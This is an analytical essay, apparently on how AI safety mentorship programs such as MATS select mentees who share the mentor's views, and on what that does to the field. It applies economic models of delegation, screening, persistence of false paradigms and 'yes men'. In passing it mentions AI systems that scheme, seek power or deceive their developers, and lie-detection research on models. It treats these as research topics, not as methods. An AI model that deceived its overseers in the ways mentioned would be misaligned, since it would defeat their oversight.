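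The value of agreement depends on how much time the mentor has to discuss decisions. In an invented example, a project involves ten decisions, each between two options, and the mentor is 80% confident in each of their own choices. They have time to discuss three decisions with the mentee, and the mentor's choice prevails in those. The mentee makes the other seven alone. If the mentee always chooses as the mentor would, the mentor expects eight good decisions. If the mentee's choices match the mentor's only half the time, the mentor expects 2.4 good decisions from the three they discuss and 3.5 from the other seven, or 5.9 in total. Agreement therefore adds about two good decisions by the mentor's estimate, but it would add none if they had time to discuss all ten.

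A fellow who works 40 hours a week and sees the mentor for one of them makes choices without the mentor for the other 39, so sharing the mentor's framing should be very valuable.

But the 80% is the mentor's own estimate. If the mentor is right only half the time, each mentee makes five good decisions. If the mentor is right 40% of the time, the mentee who always agrees makes four good decisions and the other makes 4.7. Alignment mentors have more trouble than most managers finding out how often they are right, because much of their work is aimed at systems that don't exist yet. The delegation argument can explain why a confident mentor would choose people who agree, but it gives an outsider no evidence that the confidence is justified.

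Van den Steen's *Culture Clash* finds other benefits of shared beliefs. People who share beliefs monitor one another less, communicate more and coordinate faster. They also put more effort into carrying out decisions, spend less time trying to influence what others decide, and are more satisfied. Most of these benefits apply to fellowships too. A mentor and mentee who agree on the point of a project can use their weekly hour to discuss results, and a mentee who expects the project to matter will probably work harder on it.

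The same analysis finds that people who share beliefs experiment less and collect less information, plausibly because neither sees much point in spending a week on a test that both expect to confirm what they already think. If one of them has doubts, the test might settle their disagreement, and each may expect the result to support their own view.

A mentor and mentee who share assumptions will still run plenty of experiments. They might compare two ways of detecting deception in a model, for example, if they don't know which works better. But they are likely to skip experiments that test something they both take for granted, such as whether a method that works on today's models has any chance of working on later ones. A mentee who doubted that assumption might insist on testing it, which would slow the project down but sometimes save the mentor from spending another year on the wrong approach.

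In *On the origin of shared beliefs*, Van den Steen shows that agreement often arises unintentionally. Managers screen for it, employees seek out managers they agree with, and both learn from the work that the manager directs. This shared culture is stronger where the manager has strong beliefs and employees make important decisions, which fits some alignment streams fairly well. It is also stronger in older and more successful firms, and it can persist despite turnover.

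Van den Steen suggests that strong cultures and good performance may be linked because success produces shared beliefs, rather than the other way around. The same could be true of a stream. A mentor with a record of excellent papers attracts more people who believe in the agenda and can choose among them. If the like-minded fellows then write excellent papers, the papers alone wouldn't show that a more mixed group would have done worse.

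One MATS mentor described a choice that closely fits the delegation argument. The mentor is mainly interested in people who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works, and thought most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session were fairly shallow. They believed fellows had an incentive to pursue projects with visible results, which help their careers most, even if the mentor would prefer them to spend the time thinking. For their latest cohort, the mentor therefore selected people who seemed like they would be "happy to just sit around and think" for the whole program. These were meant to be fellows who would share the mentor's priorities even when working unsupervised, though the mentor didn't yet know how it would turn out.

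The case for selecting on agreement is strongest for taste, because most of the decisions a mentee makes alone are about what to try next. A mentee who shares the mentor's taste will drop a weak result at about the point the mentor would have. A shared bet matters less for these decisions, at least when the mentor sets the direction, because the mentor is then present for the largest decision, what to work on, which comes at the start. The mentee has to be willing to work on the project for a few months, and people often do good work on projects they wouldn't have chosen. A shared bet is more useful in a stream where fellows choose their own projects, and it may increase fellows' effort in either kind of stream.

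The delegation argument gives mentors very little reason to select mentees who believe that advanced AI may be catastrophic, since a mentee's view on this rarely determines which experiment to run next. It can matter for some decisions, such as whether to publish a method that would also help someone build more dangerous systems. But those decisions are rare and important enough that a mentee should probably bring them to the mentor anyway.

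A short project strengthens some of these considerations and weakens others. The summer 2025 program at MATS lasted ten weeks, so a mentee who spent two weeks on a dead end would lose a fifth of it. The mentor also has little time to teach a mentee their taste before the mentee needs it. However, a mentor who meets a mentee every week should normally hear about a wrong turn within a week. The serious risk is that the mentee never mentions a decision because they don't realize the mentor would object to it. A shared framing helps most with this risk, because people report what they think is important.

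Many technical mentors care mainly about research ability and think people can learn strategy and taste on the job, according to someone who helps run MATS. If they are right, the delegation argument is weaker than it looks, even where it applies best, because the mentor can bring the mentee into agreement during the project. Ten weeks may be too short for full agreement, but it's probably long enough for a mentee to learn which results the mentor finds interesting.

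The gains from delegation should be larger in the 6-to-12-month extension, when mentees make more decisions. By then the mentor has watched the fellow work for a whole program and has less need to predict their behavior from their beliefs. That evidence may still be incomplete, because the organizations that MATS Research interviewed often found three-month projects too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Agreement with the mentor wouldn't show that a mentee can work independently, since someone can share all of a mentor's views and still need help every day.

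A single mentee is unlikely to overturn an agenda in ten weeks, so a mentor who chooses someone with the same assumptions gives up little experimentation on any one project. The loss adds up if the mentor makes the same choice every year and nobody else tests those assumptions.

### Why familiar work is easier to judge

A mentor may end up with like-minded mentees without seeking agreement. Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, modeled employers who have no preference for their own group and know that all groups are equally able, but can judge applicants from their own group more accurately. When such an employer picks the best prospect from a large pool, that person is likely to come from the employer's group.

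For a mentor, the relevant groups would be people who do a familiar kind of work and people who don't. An interpretability researcher can quickly tell whether an interpretability write-up is original or copies a standard method, but may have no idea whether a neat theorem about logical induction is a major advance or an exercise.

In both groups, true ability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The mentor sees a signal equal to true ability plus noise, which has a variance of 0.25 for like-minded applicants and 4 for the others. A sensible mentor discounts the signal, because an impressive answer may be partly luck or misreading. If ability and noise are both normally distributed, the best estimate of ability is the signal multiplied by 1/(1 + noise variance), which is 0.8 for like-minded applicants and 0.2 for the others.

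The signals have variances of 1.25 and 5. Multiplying a signal by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight, so the variance of the estimates is 0.8² × 1.25 = 0.8 for like-minded applicants and 0.2² × 5 = 0.2 for the others. The mentor's estimates for the second group therefore stay much closer to average. If the mentor admits anyone with an estimate above 1, the results are as follows:

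| | Like-minded applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true ability | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of noise in the signal | 0.25 | 4 |
| Weight on the signal | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Variance of estimated ability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Signal needed to pass | 1.25 | 5 |
| Share of the group that passes | 13% | 1.3% |
| Chance of passing for someone with true ability 2 | 93% | 7% |

Like-minded applicants are ten times as likely to get in, although the groups are equally able and the mentor judges each application as well as the evidence allows. Even if only a fifth of the applicants were like-minded, they would make up about 72% of those who passed. The last row is the most troubling, because the mentor will almost certainly admit someone with a true ability of 2 if their work is familiar and almost certainly reject them if it isn't, even though they are better than about 98% of applicants.

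This is probably the best defense of a mentor whose mentees all seem to think alike. To take 13% of the other group, the mentor would have to lower that group's cutoff to 0.5 and accept people with lower expected ability than some of the like-minded applicants they turned away. A mentor who wants only the most able applicants they can identify has no reason to do this.

The effect depends on how selective the mentor is. With a cutoff of 0, half of each group would pass. With a cutoff of -1, 99% of the others would pass, compared with 87% of the like-minded, because the mentor could rarely be sure that unfamiliar work was bad. A high cutoff is the relevant case for MATS, since streams ranked fewer than 9% of all applicants for summer 2026.

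It also depends on mentors discounting work they can't judge. A mentor who took every signal at face value, with the same cutoff of 1, would pass 19% of the like-minded and 33% of the others, because noisier readings produce more large overestimates. Few mentors are likely to be that credulous. They may make the opposite mistake and assume that work they can't follow is bad, which would give the like-minded an even larger advantage. But that would be a bias against unfamiliar work, and the screening model wouldn't justify it.

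Nobody has measured the noise for alignment mentors, and 0.25 and 4 are only illustrative. The noise may be large even for applicants whose work a mentor knows. According to yams, scholars' contributions repeatedly turned out better or worse than MATS staff expected, even after staff had reviewed the scholars' research plans and thought they had a good sense of their abilities. If every application is hard to judge, the noise differs less between the two groups than in the example, and like-minded applicants have a smaller advantage.

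Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga (2013), in *Why do I like people like me?*, extended the idea to applicants with several skills. Their evaluators judge a skill more accurately if they know it well themselves, and tend to prefer candidates who excel in the same skills as they do. This can happen even if the evaluator doesn't sort anyone into groups.

Suppose designing experiments and proving theorems matter equally for a project. An experimentalist mentor judges experimental skill with a noise variance of 0.25 and mathematical skill with a variance of 4, so the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2. One applicant has an ability of 2 in experiments and 0 in proofs, and another has the reverse. Their combined ability is the same, but on average the mentor will estimate it at 1.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. A mathematician would tend to rank them the other way round.

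In Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga's model, two equally productive groups with different mixes of skills receive equal treatment only if evaluators know how the groups differ and can take group membership into account. This is hard for an alignment mentor, who would need to know how people from a rival agenda usually show ability and adjust for it. A mentor who tried to be fair by ignoring an applicant's background could make the unequal treatment worse.

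The screening models are about whether a mentor can judge an applicant's work, so they give no direct reason to select on any of the three kinds of agreement. An interpretability mentor can easily judge the work of an experienced interpretability researcher who now thinks the field is a dead end, even though that researcher rejects the mentor's bet. The same mentor may find it very hard to judge the work of a physicist who has just become convinced that interpretability is the answer. A mentor who chose the physicist over the researcher couldn't explain the choice by noise.

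In practice, familiarity with a field tends to accompany a shared bet, and it is even more closely tied to taste, since taste is hard to recognize in a field you don't know. Views on catastrophe barely affect how accurately a mentor can read code or a proof. They might affect how well a mentor reads an essay about AI risk, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on such essays.

Better evidence reduces the problem, which a stronger commitment to fairness can't do. If four people each read an unfamiliar application with a noise variance of 4, and their errors are independent, their average has a noise variance of 1. The share of the second group that passes then rises from 1.3% to nearly 8%. One reader who knows the applicant's field could do better than all four. Watching people work also helps. In the exploration phase that Nanda runs, participants prepare part-time for three weeks before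 the sprint, partly by doing multi-day projects together. By the end, he has much more to go on than the original write-up, though most mentors presumably don't have time for this.

The screening argument applies before a project starts, so a short project doesn't weaken it directly, but the project's length does affect how much risk a mentor should take. An employer who can let people go after a trial may take a chance on an applicant who is hard to assess. A mentor with one place and ten weeks can't replace a mentee in week four, and will reasonably prefer the safer applicant.

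But the safer applicant is less likely to turn out exceptional. In the example, a like-minded applicant with an estimate of 1 has about a 1.3% chance of a true ability above 2, because the mentor knows fairly well how good they are. An applicant from the other group with an estimate of 0.9 just misses the cutoff, yet has an 11% chance. A mentor who needs a project finished should still take the first applicant, but a program that cares most about finding a few outstanding researchers might prefer the second. For that program, rejecting the second applicant would be an example of the myopia that the LessWrong commenter worried about.

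Shorter trials would make it less risky for a mentor to take an applicant whose work they can't judge, because the mentor wouldn't have to commit their only place for the whole program. Some of the organizations that MATS Research interviewed suggested four-week work trials just to assess people, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research.

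## The case that this selection keeps weak ideas alive

One like-minded mentee does a mentor little harm, but the harm can grow when every mentor chooses this way, because some mentees later become mentors and choose mentees of their own. Two economists modeled how this can affect a science over time and found that a slight preference for people who agree can be enough for a worse theory to displace a better one, even if believers in the worse theory are no more biased than anyone else.

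### Two paradigms and a biased judge

Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, imagine a science with two paradigms, or rival views of the subject that guide what researchers study and how they explain it. The Better paradigm is more accurate than the Worse one, but nobody knows which is which.

In the model, every scientist keeps one paradigm for life. Tenured scientists train students, who adopt their advisor's paradigm and then come up for tenure. A randomly chosen tenured scientist judges each candidate. Successful candidates then train and judge others, and the rest leave. The strength of the Better paradigm, σ, is the share of tenured scientists who hold it.

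An unbiased judge looks only at the quality of a candidate's research. Better candidates do better work on average, but luck and skill matter too, so the judge sometimes rejects a Better candidate or accepts a Worse one. Akerlof and Michaillat use two terms from statistics to describe the judge's accuracy. Significance, α, is the chance that the judge rejects a Better candidate. Power, 1 − β, is the chance that the judge rejects a Worse candidate, so β is the chance that the judge accepts a Worse candidate. The gap between power and significance measures how well research quality distinguishes the two paradigms.

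Homophily enters as a number ε between 0 and 1, which is the same for both sides:

| | Better judge | Worse judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rejecting a Better candidate | (1 − ε)α | (1 + ε)α |
| Chance of passing a Worse candidate | (1 − ε)β | (1 + ε)β |

A candidate meets a Better judge with probability σ and a Worse judge with probability 1 − σ. Averaging over the two and subtracting the Worse candidates' chance of passing from the Better candidates' chance gives

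J(σ) = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ

The Better paradigm's share then changes at the rate

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ)

where λ is the number of students each tenured scientist trains per year. Retirement drops out because both sides retire at the same rate. The Better paradigm gains ground when J is positive and loses it when J is negative. J is lowest when σ is near zero, so a better idea is in most danger when few established people believe it.

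If J is positive even at σ = 0, the Better paradigm always wins in the end. This requires

1 − β ≥ α + ε/(1 + ε)

If power is lower than that, the outcome depends on a threshold:

σ* = ½[1 − (1 − α − β)/((α + β)ε)]

The Better paradigm takes over if it starts above σ* and dies out if it starts below. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a lack of experiments slows the weeding out of false theories but doesn't prevent it. In the model, this is true when there is no bias (ε = 0). With any bias, the Worse paradigm can survive if power is low enough.

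### One case on each side of the condition

Suppose ε is 0.2 and α is 0.4. The Better paradigm is safe if power is at least 0.4 + 0.2/1.2, or about 0.57. The table compares one science with power of 0.5 and another with power of 0.7. In both, 10% of tenured scientists start by believing the Better paradigm.

| | Low power | High power |
|---|---|---|
| Power (1 − β) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Better candidates who pass | 53.6% | 53.6% |
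| Worse candidates who pass | 58.0% | 34.8% |
| Threshold σ* | 22% | none |
| Result | Better dies out | Better takes over |

In the low-power science, unbiased judges would pass 60% of Better candidates and 50% of Worse ones. But nine in ten judges believe the Worse paradigm, and their mild favoritism is enough to make Worse candidates pass more often. If each tenured scientist trains one student a year, the Better share falls from 10% to 5% in about 14 years. In the high-power science, the Better share reaches a majority in about ten years.

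If the Better paradigm had started at 30% in the low-power science, 56.8% of its candidates would have passed, compared with 54% of the others, and it would have won. The evidence and the bias are the same in both versions, so an outsider can learn very little about who is right from agreement among established scientists.

A declining paradigm can recover if its evidence improves. Power has to rise above about 0.54 when the paradigm's share is 10%, and above 0.55 when its share is 5%, so waiting makes recovery slightly harder.

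Akerlof and Michaillat trace low power to two causes. Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet. Copernicus published his sun-centered model in 1543 and won few converts for almost a century, until Galileo's telescopes showed things the old model couldn't easily explain. In other cases the evidence exists but doesn't affect who gets promoted. George Crile's comparison of breast cancer operations, published in 1961, found that radical mastectomy saved no more lives than much less invasive surgery. Radical mastectomy still made up 86% of surgical treatments in 1968, and a randomized trial didn't settle the matter until 1981. Meanwhile, trainees qualified as breast cancer surgeons by showing they could perform radical mastectomies.

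Mentors who choose people for how fast they can carry out an established agenda are uncomfortably similar to the surgeons. A good interpretability experiment shows that an applicant can do interpretability. It is much weaker evidence that interpretability will make later AI systems safe, and a mentor could select excellent experimenters for years without learning anything about whether it will.

These cases illustrate the model but don't measure ε. *Beetles*, an earlier working paper (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017), describes a study that comes closer to measuring it. The study looked at small areas of the life sciences after a star researcher died early. The star's collaborators published about 20% less, while others in those areas published about 8% more. Most of the increase came from newcomers, whose papers were highly cited on average, and fewer newcomers arrived where the star had trained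 many students. This fits the idea that established groups hold rivals back, although newcomers may simply have preferred not to compete with a star.

### How well the model fits alignment

The power to judge alignment research probably varies with the question. Researchers can often find out which of two methods works better on today's models, but not whether either will work on later ones, and they disagree even about which proposals are good. So a mentor may be well able to judge work within an agenda but have very little power to judge the agenda itself.

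More data wouldn't automatically help. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) covers 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24 and did not improve over the period. These figures describe experiments, so they don't directly measure how well mentors judge applicants. One possible explanation in the paper is that careers reward the number of publications, so researchers spread their resources over many weak studies, often without meaning to. Fellows who need a visible result within ten or twelve weeks may face similar pressure.

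High selectivity makes the condition easier to fail. Suppose an unbiased mentor would accept 10% of applicants with the better bet and 8% of those with the worse one. Power is 0.92 and significance is 0.90, so the worse bet can survive once ε passes about 0.02. A bias of 0.02 is much larger than it sounds, because raising the chance of rejection from 90% to 91.8% cuts the chance of acceptance by almost a fifth, but a mentor could easily be that biased without noticing.

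The model fits alignment less well, partly because a fellow's place is temporary and doesn't make them a judge of later candidates. To become one, a fellow usually has to get an extension, then a job, and then enough standing to supervise. This slows the process and divides the selection among several stages. Akerlof and Michaillat also model a promotion ladder in which people on each rung judge candidates from the rung below, and find that bias can make the better type rarer at every level. If people with a minority bet had nine tenths of everyone else's chance at each of four stages, their share would fall from 10% to about 7%. Some stages, such as the MATS extension, leave little room for bias because most fellows who apply get it.

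The slower pace also allows more time to gather evidence. In the low-power example, the better idea took 14 years to lose half its share, and many people in AI safety expect superintelligent AI within a decade. If a mentor trained three people a year, the same loss would take under five years. Even so, someone with short timelines would worry less about a good agenda disappearing than about too few people working on it while it can still help.

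In the model, rejected candidates leave for good, whereas real alignment applicants can try again, join another program or work independently. But extra attempts don't help the better idea much if the same kinds of judges decide each time. If everyone in the low-power example gets a second chance, 78.5% of Better candidates eventually pass, compared with 82.4% of Worse ones. The gap shrinks a little, but the Worse paradigm keeps its advantage however many attempts people get.

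Letting candidates choose their judge makes much more difference. If every candidate in the same example went to a judge from their own side, 68% of Better candidates and 60% of Worse ones would pass, and the better idea would gain supporters however few it started with. Self-selection, which makes individual streams look uniform, can therefore protect a minority agenda, but only if that agenda has mentors. The program's choice of mentors may therefore be the decision that most resembles tenure. Adding judges to a panel wouldn't be enough, because Akerlof and Michaillat find that the Worse paradigm can still win when committees decide.

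People also change their minds, which the main model rules out. *Beetles* includes a version in which some students switch to the rival paradigm, and in which bias adds or subtracts a fixed number of percentage points instead of multiplying the chances. With a bias of 10 points and a β of 0.5, the starting point stops mattering once more than about one student in ten switches, and the Better paradigm ends up with a majority as long as judges can tell the two apart at all. Nobody seems to know how many alignment mentees switch. Some established researchers do, so an agenda can lose support before its believers leave the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Nanda has lost much of his confidence in fully reverse-engineering networks, and that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability.

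Most agendas also aren't strict rivals. Agent foundations and interpretability could both prove useful, and biased selection would then do harm by dividing people poorly between them, rather than by making a false theory dominant.

### Shelter for new agendas, and dissent that is wrong

A defender of like-minded selection can use the same model. New agendas often look bad at first, and someone who half believes in one may leave after the first failed experiment. A small group that hires people who believe in its agenda might keep going long enough to find out whether the idea works.

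The mathematics in *Beetles* supports this. Suppose the gap between power and significance is 10 percentage points and both sides have a bias of 10 points. The Better paradigm then needs the support of 25% of established scientists to survive. If its supporters raise their own bias to 30 points, they need only 12.5%. But the same increase would also help a minority that believed the Worse paradigm, cutting the share it needs to win from 75% to 37.5%.

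Sheltering ideas from doubters therefore makes most sense for small groups whose ideas haven't been properly tested, and those ideas need to be tested later. Refine, a program meant to help people develop new alignment agendas, was one attempt to provide such shelter. The argument is much weaker when an agenda already has many mentors and they still turn doubters away.

Another reply is that some dissenters are wrong. When the judges are right, their favoritism helps the better ideas win. If everyone with tenure in the low-power example believed the Better paradigm, its candidates would have a 28-point advantage, compared with 10 points under unbiased judges. If everyone with tenure believed the Worse paradigm, Better candidates would be 8 points behind. A mentor who relies on this reply needs evidence that their own paradigm is the better one. Confidence isn't evidence, because mentors who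 believe the worse paradigm feel equally confident.

A mentor can fairly turn down an applicant who refuses to accept a well-replicated result about today's models. Such an applicant resembles Joseph Priestley, an example Akerlof and Michaillat mention. Priestley went on believing that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston after Lavoisier's experiments had shown otherwise, and the historian Thomas Kuhn judged that he had ceased to be a scientist. An applicant who accepts the result but doubts that it will hold for later models isn't in Priestley's position, because no experiment has settled that question.

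### When the mentor's opinion is the yardstick

Mentors who worry about all this might try to find out what applicants really think. Unfortunately, applicants know who will be reading their answers.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when firms evaluate performance subjectively. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best value for part of a design. An employee can also estimate it, and the estimate is more accurate if the employee works harder. The boss already has a less accurate estimate. If nobody will ever learn more about the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

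An employee who has no idea what the boss thinks should be honest, because their best guess at the truth is also their best guess at the boss's estimate. Once they learn something about the boss's opinion, they do better by moving their answer toward it. This can happen without anyone being foolish or corrupt, because the boss wants to reward effort and can measure it only by comparing the employee's answer with the boss's own estimate.

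Suppose a mentor asks applicants how likely a lie-detection method is to work on much more capable models. One applicant has tried the method, seen it fail some tests, and thinks the chance is 30%. If they don't know the mentor's view, they have no reason to write anything else. But if they have read a post in which the mentor puts it at 70%, they might write 60% and mention a few caveats. The mentor then sees a thoughtful person who nearly agrees, and doesn't hear about the failed tests.

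Alignment mentors make their opinions unusually easy to learn through their posts and program pages. This helps outsiders, but it also lets applicants work out what to say.

When applicants feign agreement, the mentor loses information. Say 100 people apply, of whom 40 share the mentor's bet and 60 doubt it, and half the doubters write as if they believed it. The mentor then reads 70 supportive answers, 30 of them from doubters. The answers are a poor guide to who agrees, and a mentor who hoped to learn whether the bet was sound doesn't hear those 30 people's objections. The mentor may even become more confident in the bet, although many of the supportive answers only repeat the mentor's own posts.

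Prendergast also found that conformity tends to make decision-making more centralized. In a stream, a mentor who suspects that mentees are repeating the mentor's own views will reasonably give their opinions less weight and make more decisions alone. That would undo much of the benefit of delegation. The incentive to conform may be stronger after admission, since a fellow who wants the extension needs the mentor's endorsement and by then knows the mentor's opinions much better.

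Research proposals have a related problem. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more about several projects than the person choosing among them. The two have the same preferences about the projects, but the chooser can also reject them all for an outside option, and the adviser doesn't consider how much that option is worth to the chooser. When the outside option is moderately attractive, the adviser recommends projects that look better to the chooser, even when another project would be better for both. A mentor can similarly reject a proposal and take someone else, so an applicant who privately thinks a strange project is best may propose a familiar one, even if the mentor would have preferred the strange one after seeing all the evidence.

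Economists disagree about how hard the problem is to fix. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply to Prendergast that a firm can design contracts under which workers both make an effort and report truthfully. Mentors don't write such contracts for applicants, but they can change what they reward. Nanda asks applicants to teach him something new, so they gain little by repeating his posts. Soares and Hebbar asked for loopholes in MIRI's arguments. Applicants can also disagree for show, by choosing an objection the mentor will enjoy answering.

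Mentors would do better to ask applicants questions with checkable answers. If an applicant runs a lie detector on a new model and reports how often it fails, the mentor can rerun the test, so the applicant gains less by guessing what the mentor expects. This works best where the field already has good tests, but the mentor's opinion is often still the only standard for judging which agenda will matter in the end.

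### Critics of effective altruism and AI safety

Carla Zoe Cremer made a similar argument in 2020 about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its members often prefer to work with people they consider "value-aligned", a term that here describes people, not AI. Cremer accepted that agreement makes a group efficient, since nobody has to keep defending the basics. But she objected that a movement so uncertain about its goal depends on noticing its mistakes, and that people who share assumptions are bad at noticing them.

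She described how the problem could grow without bad intentions. Leaders fund and hire people who think like them. Others learn what a value-aligned person is like, and those who don't fit leave or never join. Minor criticism remains welcome and reassures everyone that the group is open to correction. Deeper criticism is risky, because colleagues may conclude that the critic hasn't understood. The doom-list problem that Soares and Hebbar set invited minor criticism more readily than deeper criticism.

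Cremer acknowledged that her evidence was limited. She relied largely on her own experience between 2015 and 2020 and asked for better data on how much members agree. She also cited surveys of moral views. In 2019, 81% of effective altruists in one survey favored consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, compared with 23% of philosophers. But consequentialists may be more likely to join the movement, which would make much of this gap induced homophily. Cremer also allowed that consequentialism might be correct.

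*Value-aligned* can also come to mean more than people intend. *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, a later critique that draws on Cremer's proposed reforms, argues that effective altruists usually use the term for someone who accepts a particular package of philosophical, political and methodological views, not just someone dedicated to doing the most good. The same could happen in a program that asks for "mission alignment", as MATS does. Reviewers might begin by checking that applicants take AI risk seriously and end up preferring those who also favor the usual ways of reducing it.

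Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday*. They studied web forums, career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that the community recruits people and produces knowledge through practices that reinforce each other. A student may join a reading group, follow the community's career advice, and then do research that draws on its forums. The MIRI exercises served as an application test and also offered prizes.

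Their analysis makes it plausible that people absorb the field's framings long before they meet a mentor. It doesn't estimate how much of the resulting agreement comes from selection, or show that the shared beliefs are false. Physics students also learn from physicists and go on to produce more physics. On Akerlof and Michaillat's account, physics differs because it has strong tests whose results affect who succeeds.

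Transformer's late-2025 article argues that AI safety research is concentrated in a few small clusters instead of spread across more approaches. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Some researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover methods their own field already had. If they are right, the newcomers' mentors may be failing to use existing evidence, as the surgeons did, and better experiments alone wouldn't fix that.

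The article also describes a group of researchers who compare studies of scheming AI with the ape language research of 50 years ago. They worry that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into a model's behavior. They take the risk of scheming seriously and want stricter standards for claims about it. A mentor who shares their concern would have a practical reason to include a skeptic on a scheming project, who would be more likely to look for an ordinary explanation.

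Insularity saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that choosing someone he already knows is "so much easier" than vetting a stranger. This is reasonable when applications are noisy and time is short. But it also lets a field become more uniform without anyone intending it, because the people a researcher already knows have often read the same things and argued with the same people.

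In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the tacit assumptions behind existential risk from AI and argue for shifting attention from the worst possible outcomes to how AI is embedded in society. A prospective mentee who agreed with them would doubt the premise the mentors share, so a choice of mentors would help that person much less than it helps someone who accepts the premise but favors a less popular research agenda.

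## The case for testing belief in AI risk more strictly

Some people in the field think MATS checks applicants' assumptions too little. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure (the organization behind the LessWrong forum), made this complaint in the comments on Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), claiming that by the end of a MATS program half the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". Kidd, then co-executive director of MATS and now its CEO, replied that in his experience this was incorrect.

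Lermen, who was in the MATS 4.0 and 8.0 cohorts, thought Habryka's claim was "sadly somewhat true". Some people he talked to in 8.0 seemed never to have thought about existential risk from AI. But he thought a majority of the cohort, closer to 55% than 80%, were very concerned about it. A significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. These are all impressions, and someone can be very concerned about a risk without being able to explain it well, so Lermen's estimate doesn't refute Habryka's claim.

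### Lermen's closed-book test

Lermen proposed that applicants answer some basic alignment questions without the internet or a language model. He suggested four:

- Why could a system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviors over others, develop a drive for power?
- Why might training give an AI strange and unpredictable preferences?
- Why would something smarter than people be very dangerous, or why not?
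- Why should people expect only one critical attempt at alignment, or why not?

He also suggested that applicants pick a leading writer on AI safety and restate that person's basic views from memory. He thinks safety researchers read Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky less than they used to, even though judgment about research matters more now that AI can do much of the implementation. Sodium, a LessWrong user, guessed with about 70% confidence that most people who had become seriously interested in AI safety in the previous year hadn't even skimmed *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a trained model could acquire goals of its own.

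A program could instead admit people and teach them the arguments. Lermen remembered having to take a safety course before MATS 4.0 but not before 8.0. This may be because MATS's course requirement for summer 2025 exempted people who had already taken one. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the program replaced a course called Alignment 201 with discussions of AI strategy. Kidd said MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but that engagement was generally lower than in its seminars.

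AI is now so prominent that Lermen expects people to have thought about its consequences already. He doubts that an hour's course would do much for someone who hasn't concluded that AI is existentially dangerous, so he thinks programs might have to select people who "already get it".

His other main suggestion was that MATS should advertise its purpose more bluntly. If the website said that AI could kill everyone, people who mainly wanted a good line on their résumé might not apply. Relying on self-selection in this way would take much less work than marking a test. The blunt wording might also put off capable people who find the claim overblown but would have changed their minds after looking into it.

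### Motivation as a steering tool

Habryka argues that a program has little control over its participants once they leave. A company can move an employee to another project or fire them, but MATS trains people for a few months and then they take whatever job they like. He called it an "early career training program with no accountability", and argued that selecting for and cultivating motivation is by far the best way it has to influence what participants do later. Without that, he expects people to follow money and prestige, or to do "kind of random things".

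This is a form of the delegation argument applied to careers. A mentee's view of catastrophe may well decide which job they take next, even if it matters little to their next experiment. A program that aims to reduce AI risk over decades should therefore care about that view, even if the mentor doesn't.

People in this discussion most fear capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful. One participant said it would be pretty bad if fellows did good safety research during MATS and then worked on capabilities at OpenAI. They thought people who understood the arguments for why AI might go badly would be much less likely to do this, though some still would.

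A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The participant they most obviously influenced seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end of the workshop. A few months later, that person quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

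The story is better evidence for the fear than for the test. By the end of the workshop, this participant could presumably have explained why AI was dangerous and would have sincerely said they wanted to help. Many people also join AI companies because they take the risk seriously and think it is better for careful people to be there.

The problem also looks small in the available numbers. In one count of what MATS mentees went on to do, 1.4% were working on capabilities, 49% had alignment or control jobs, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. This wouldn't reassure Habryka much, since he also objects to much of the safety work inside the leading AI companies. The count also can't show whether applicants with less interest in existential risk are the ones who leave. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit of 17 programs by an evaluation specialist, found that none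 published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants.

### Agreeing about the risk and arguing about the research

Wanting more intellectual diversity can be a reason to support stricter testing. One commenter in Lermen's thread wanted fellows to understand AI risk better, partly because it would make them harder to lead. The commenter recalled that between a third and a half of the projects in MATS 5.0 were in mechanistic interpretability, and worried about sending strong engineers into that work who couldn't judge its usefulness and had to defer to a particular set of senior researchers. They thought the field would be meaningfully worse off if MATS had continued this way. MATS later moved away from this concentration, though the commenter wasn't sure how that happened.

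A mentee can question a mentor's choice of research direction only if they have some idea of what the research is for. Suppose an engineer joins a project to find which components of a model produce a certain behavior. If they know only that goal, they can tell the mentor whether the experiment worked. If they also understand why someone might expect a later model to deceive its developers, they can ask whether the method would still work on a model trying to defeat it. They might decide that it wouldn't and look for another project.

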